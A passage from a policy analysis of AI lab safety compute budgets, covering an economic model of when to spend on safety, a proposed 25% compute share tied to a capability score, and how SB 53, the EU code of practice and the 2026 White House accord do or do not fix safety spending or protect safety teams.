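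The result depends even more on how customers value extra service. Gan assumes that four times as much service is worth twice as much to them. If its value levelled off faster, taking the safety budget from capability research would lose less value, however much service customers could use. If it levelled off more slowly, taking the budget from customers would always lose less. A regulator would need much better evidence on this point before using the model to decide where the safety budget should come from.

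The results on timing and on mixed research give firmer guidance, because the reasoning behind them holds over a wide range of numbers. Knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger, and misjudging whether safety work speeds up progress changes how much is lost by imposing a rule. But the model assumes that the regulator can see every use of compute and enforce the division, and that the lab has no interests of its own. It can therefore help a regulator choose a safety budget, but not get a reluctant company to keep to it.

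### A 25% share tied to a capability score

Others have proposed specific shares for safety. As Gan notes, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. If research and development took 70% of a lab's spending, a third of it would be about 23% of total spending. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 19 November 2026) proposed a share of compute that would start at 25% when AI reaches 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The share would keep rising as models improved beyond 205. GPT-6 Astra scored 169.

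The 25% comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of the cost of building a plant, as a lower-bound estimate. The trigger comes from comparing the worst nuclear accident, which ptd estimates caused $700 billion in damage, with the most damaging AI attack, arguably the 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which it puts at $3–6 billion. ptd also assumes that AI becomes twice as dangerous with every five points. Going from the Binance loss to $700 billion takes about seven or eight doublings, which puts the matching score between about 203 and 208.

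Each link in that argument is weak, as ptd partly admits. The five-point rule comes from a past relationship between the index and the length of tasks an AI agent can complete, but longer tasks do not translate directly into damage. The Binance theft is a doubtful starting point because the company's investigation described months of preparation and sham job interviews as well as the hijacking of an AI tool. The comparison between construction costs and compute is loose because the money in nuclear construction mostly goes to protections engineers already understand, while alignment researchers are still looking for theirs.

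The timing is a bigger problem. ptd cites an estimate that AI will outperform top human experts at about 210 points, only five points above the trigger. Gan's 18-month period ends at that point, and in the model the best time for extra safety compute is at the beginning. A lab could also reach 205 with an internal model months before anyone outside could test it.

The proposal improves on OpenAI's pledge in one way, because an outside organisation publishes the score and a company could not postpone its duty by redefining the threshold. ptd calls 25% obviously not enough, but offers it as a figure that companies might accept now and governments could build on. A company that agreed would still have to state the total that the 25% is a share of and open its records to an auditor.

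### What laws and agreements require

The attorneys general of Delaware and California attached conditions to OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, but none of the published conditions sets an amount of compute or a number of staff for safety work. Within a year, OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team and reportedly its Preparedness team, and neither attorney general is publicly known to have objected. One condition bars directors from considering stockholders' interests when they decide safety issues. It could protect a safety budget if the board voted on one, but managers have apparently made OpenAI's compute decisions.

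California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger, or about a breach of the law, the company may not punish them. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous way to report such concerns internally.

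These protections cover a person who speaks up, not the team or its budget. A safety researcher could not use them to challenge a cut in compute unless the cut broke the law or created a danger of that kind. They also do not list private evaluators among the people an employee may tell, so the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October would probably have needed another legal basis to protect what they told METR.

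SB 53 could still make a voluntary pledge enforceable. If a company wrote a minimum safety budget into its framework, missing it would break the law, and the law would protect an employee who reported the shortfall. Dean and Larsen suggest putting compute disclosures in the framework for a similar reason, until a channel with stronger penalties is available. Fines under SB 53 are limited to $1 million per violation. At its revenue rate at the end of 2025, OpenAI earned that much in less than half an hour. The company could also remove the minimum by publishing a revised framework with its reasons for the change.

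The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a budget rule. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give the people responsible for managing serious risks appropriate staff, money, information and compute. The code does not define "appropriate" or stop a company from moving those responsibilities to other people. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which carries fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

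The White House accord of September 2026 is the only one of these measures that explicitly calls for a team. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reported that the accord was "morally binding" and that federal legislation might follow.

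In early December the companies agreed on deadlines, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to set minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. None of these commitments specifies the internal team's size, budget or reporting line, so a team as small as xAI's, which reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, would seem to meet them.

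| Measure | Who can enforce it | Does it fix safety spending? | Does it protect a team? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on OpenAI's restructuring | Attorneys general of Delaware and California | No | No, but a safety committee can halt releases |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | Only if a company puts an amount in its own framework | No, but it protects individual staff who report dangers or violations |
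| EU code of practice | European Commission, through the AI Act | No amount, only "appropriate" resources | No, but people with assigned duties must have resources |
| White House accord | Nobody | No | Each company must have a team, of any size |

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, saw a giant loophole in the accord and asked who would audit the AI auditors. The question is fair, though Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and so has a commercial interest in the answer. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. They could check a safety budget only if the company had one and kept records of it. Gan points out that Anthropic's stock market filing describes planning compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". An auditor who wanted to know how much compute Anthropic's safety researchers had received would probably first have to ask the company to start recording it.
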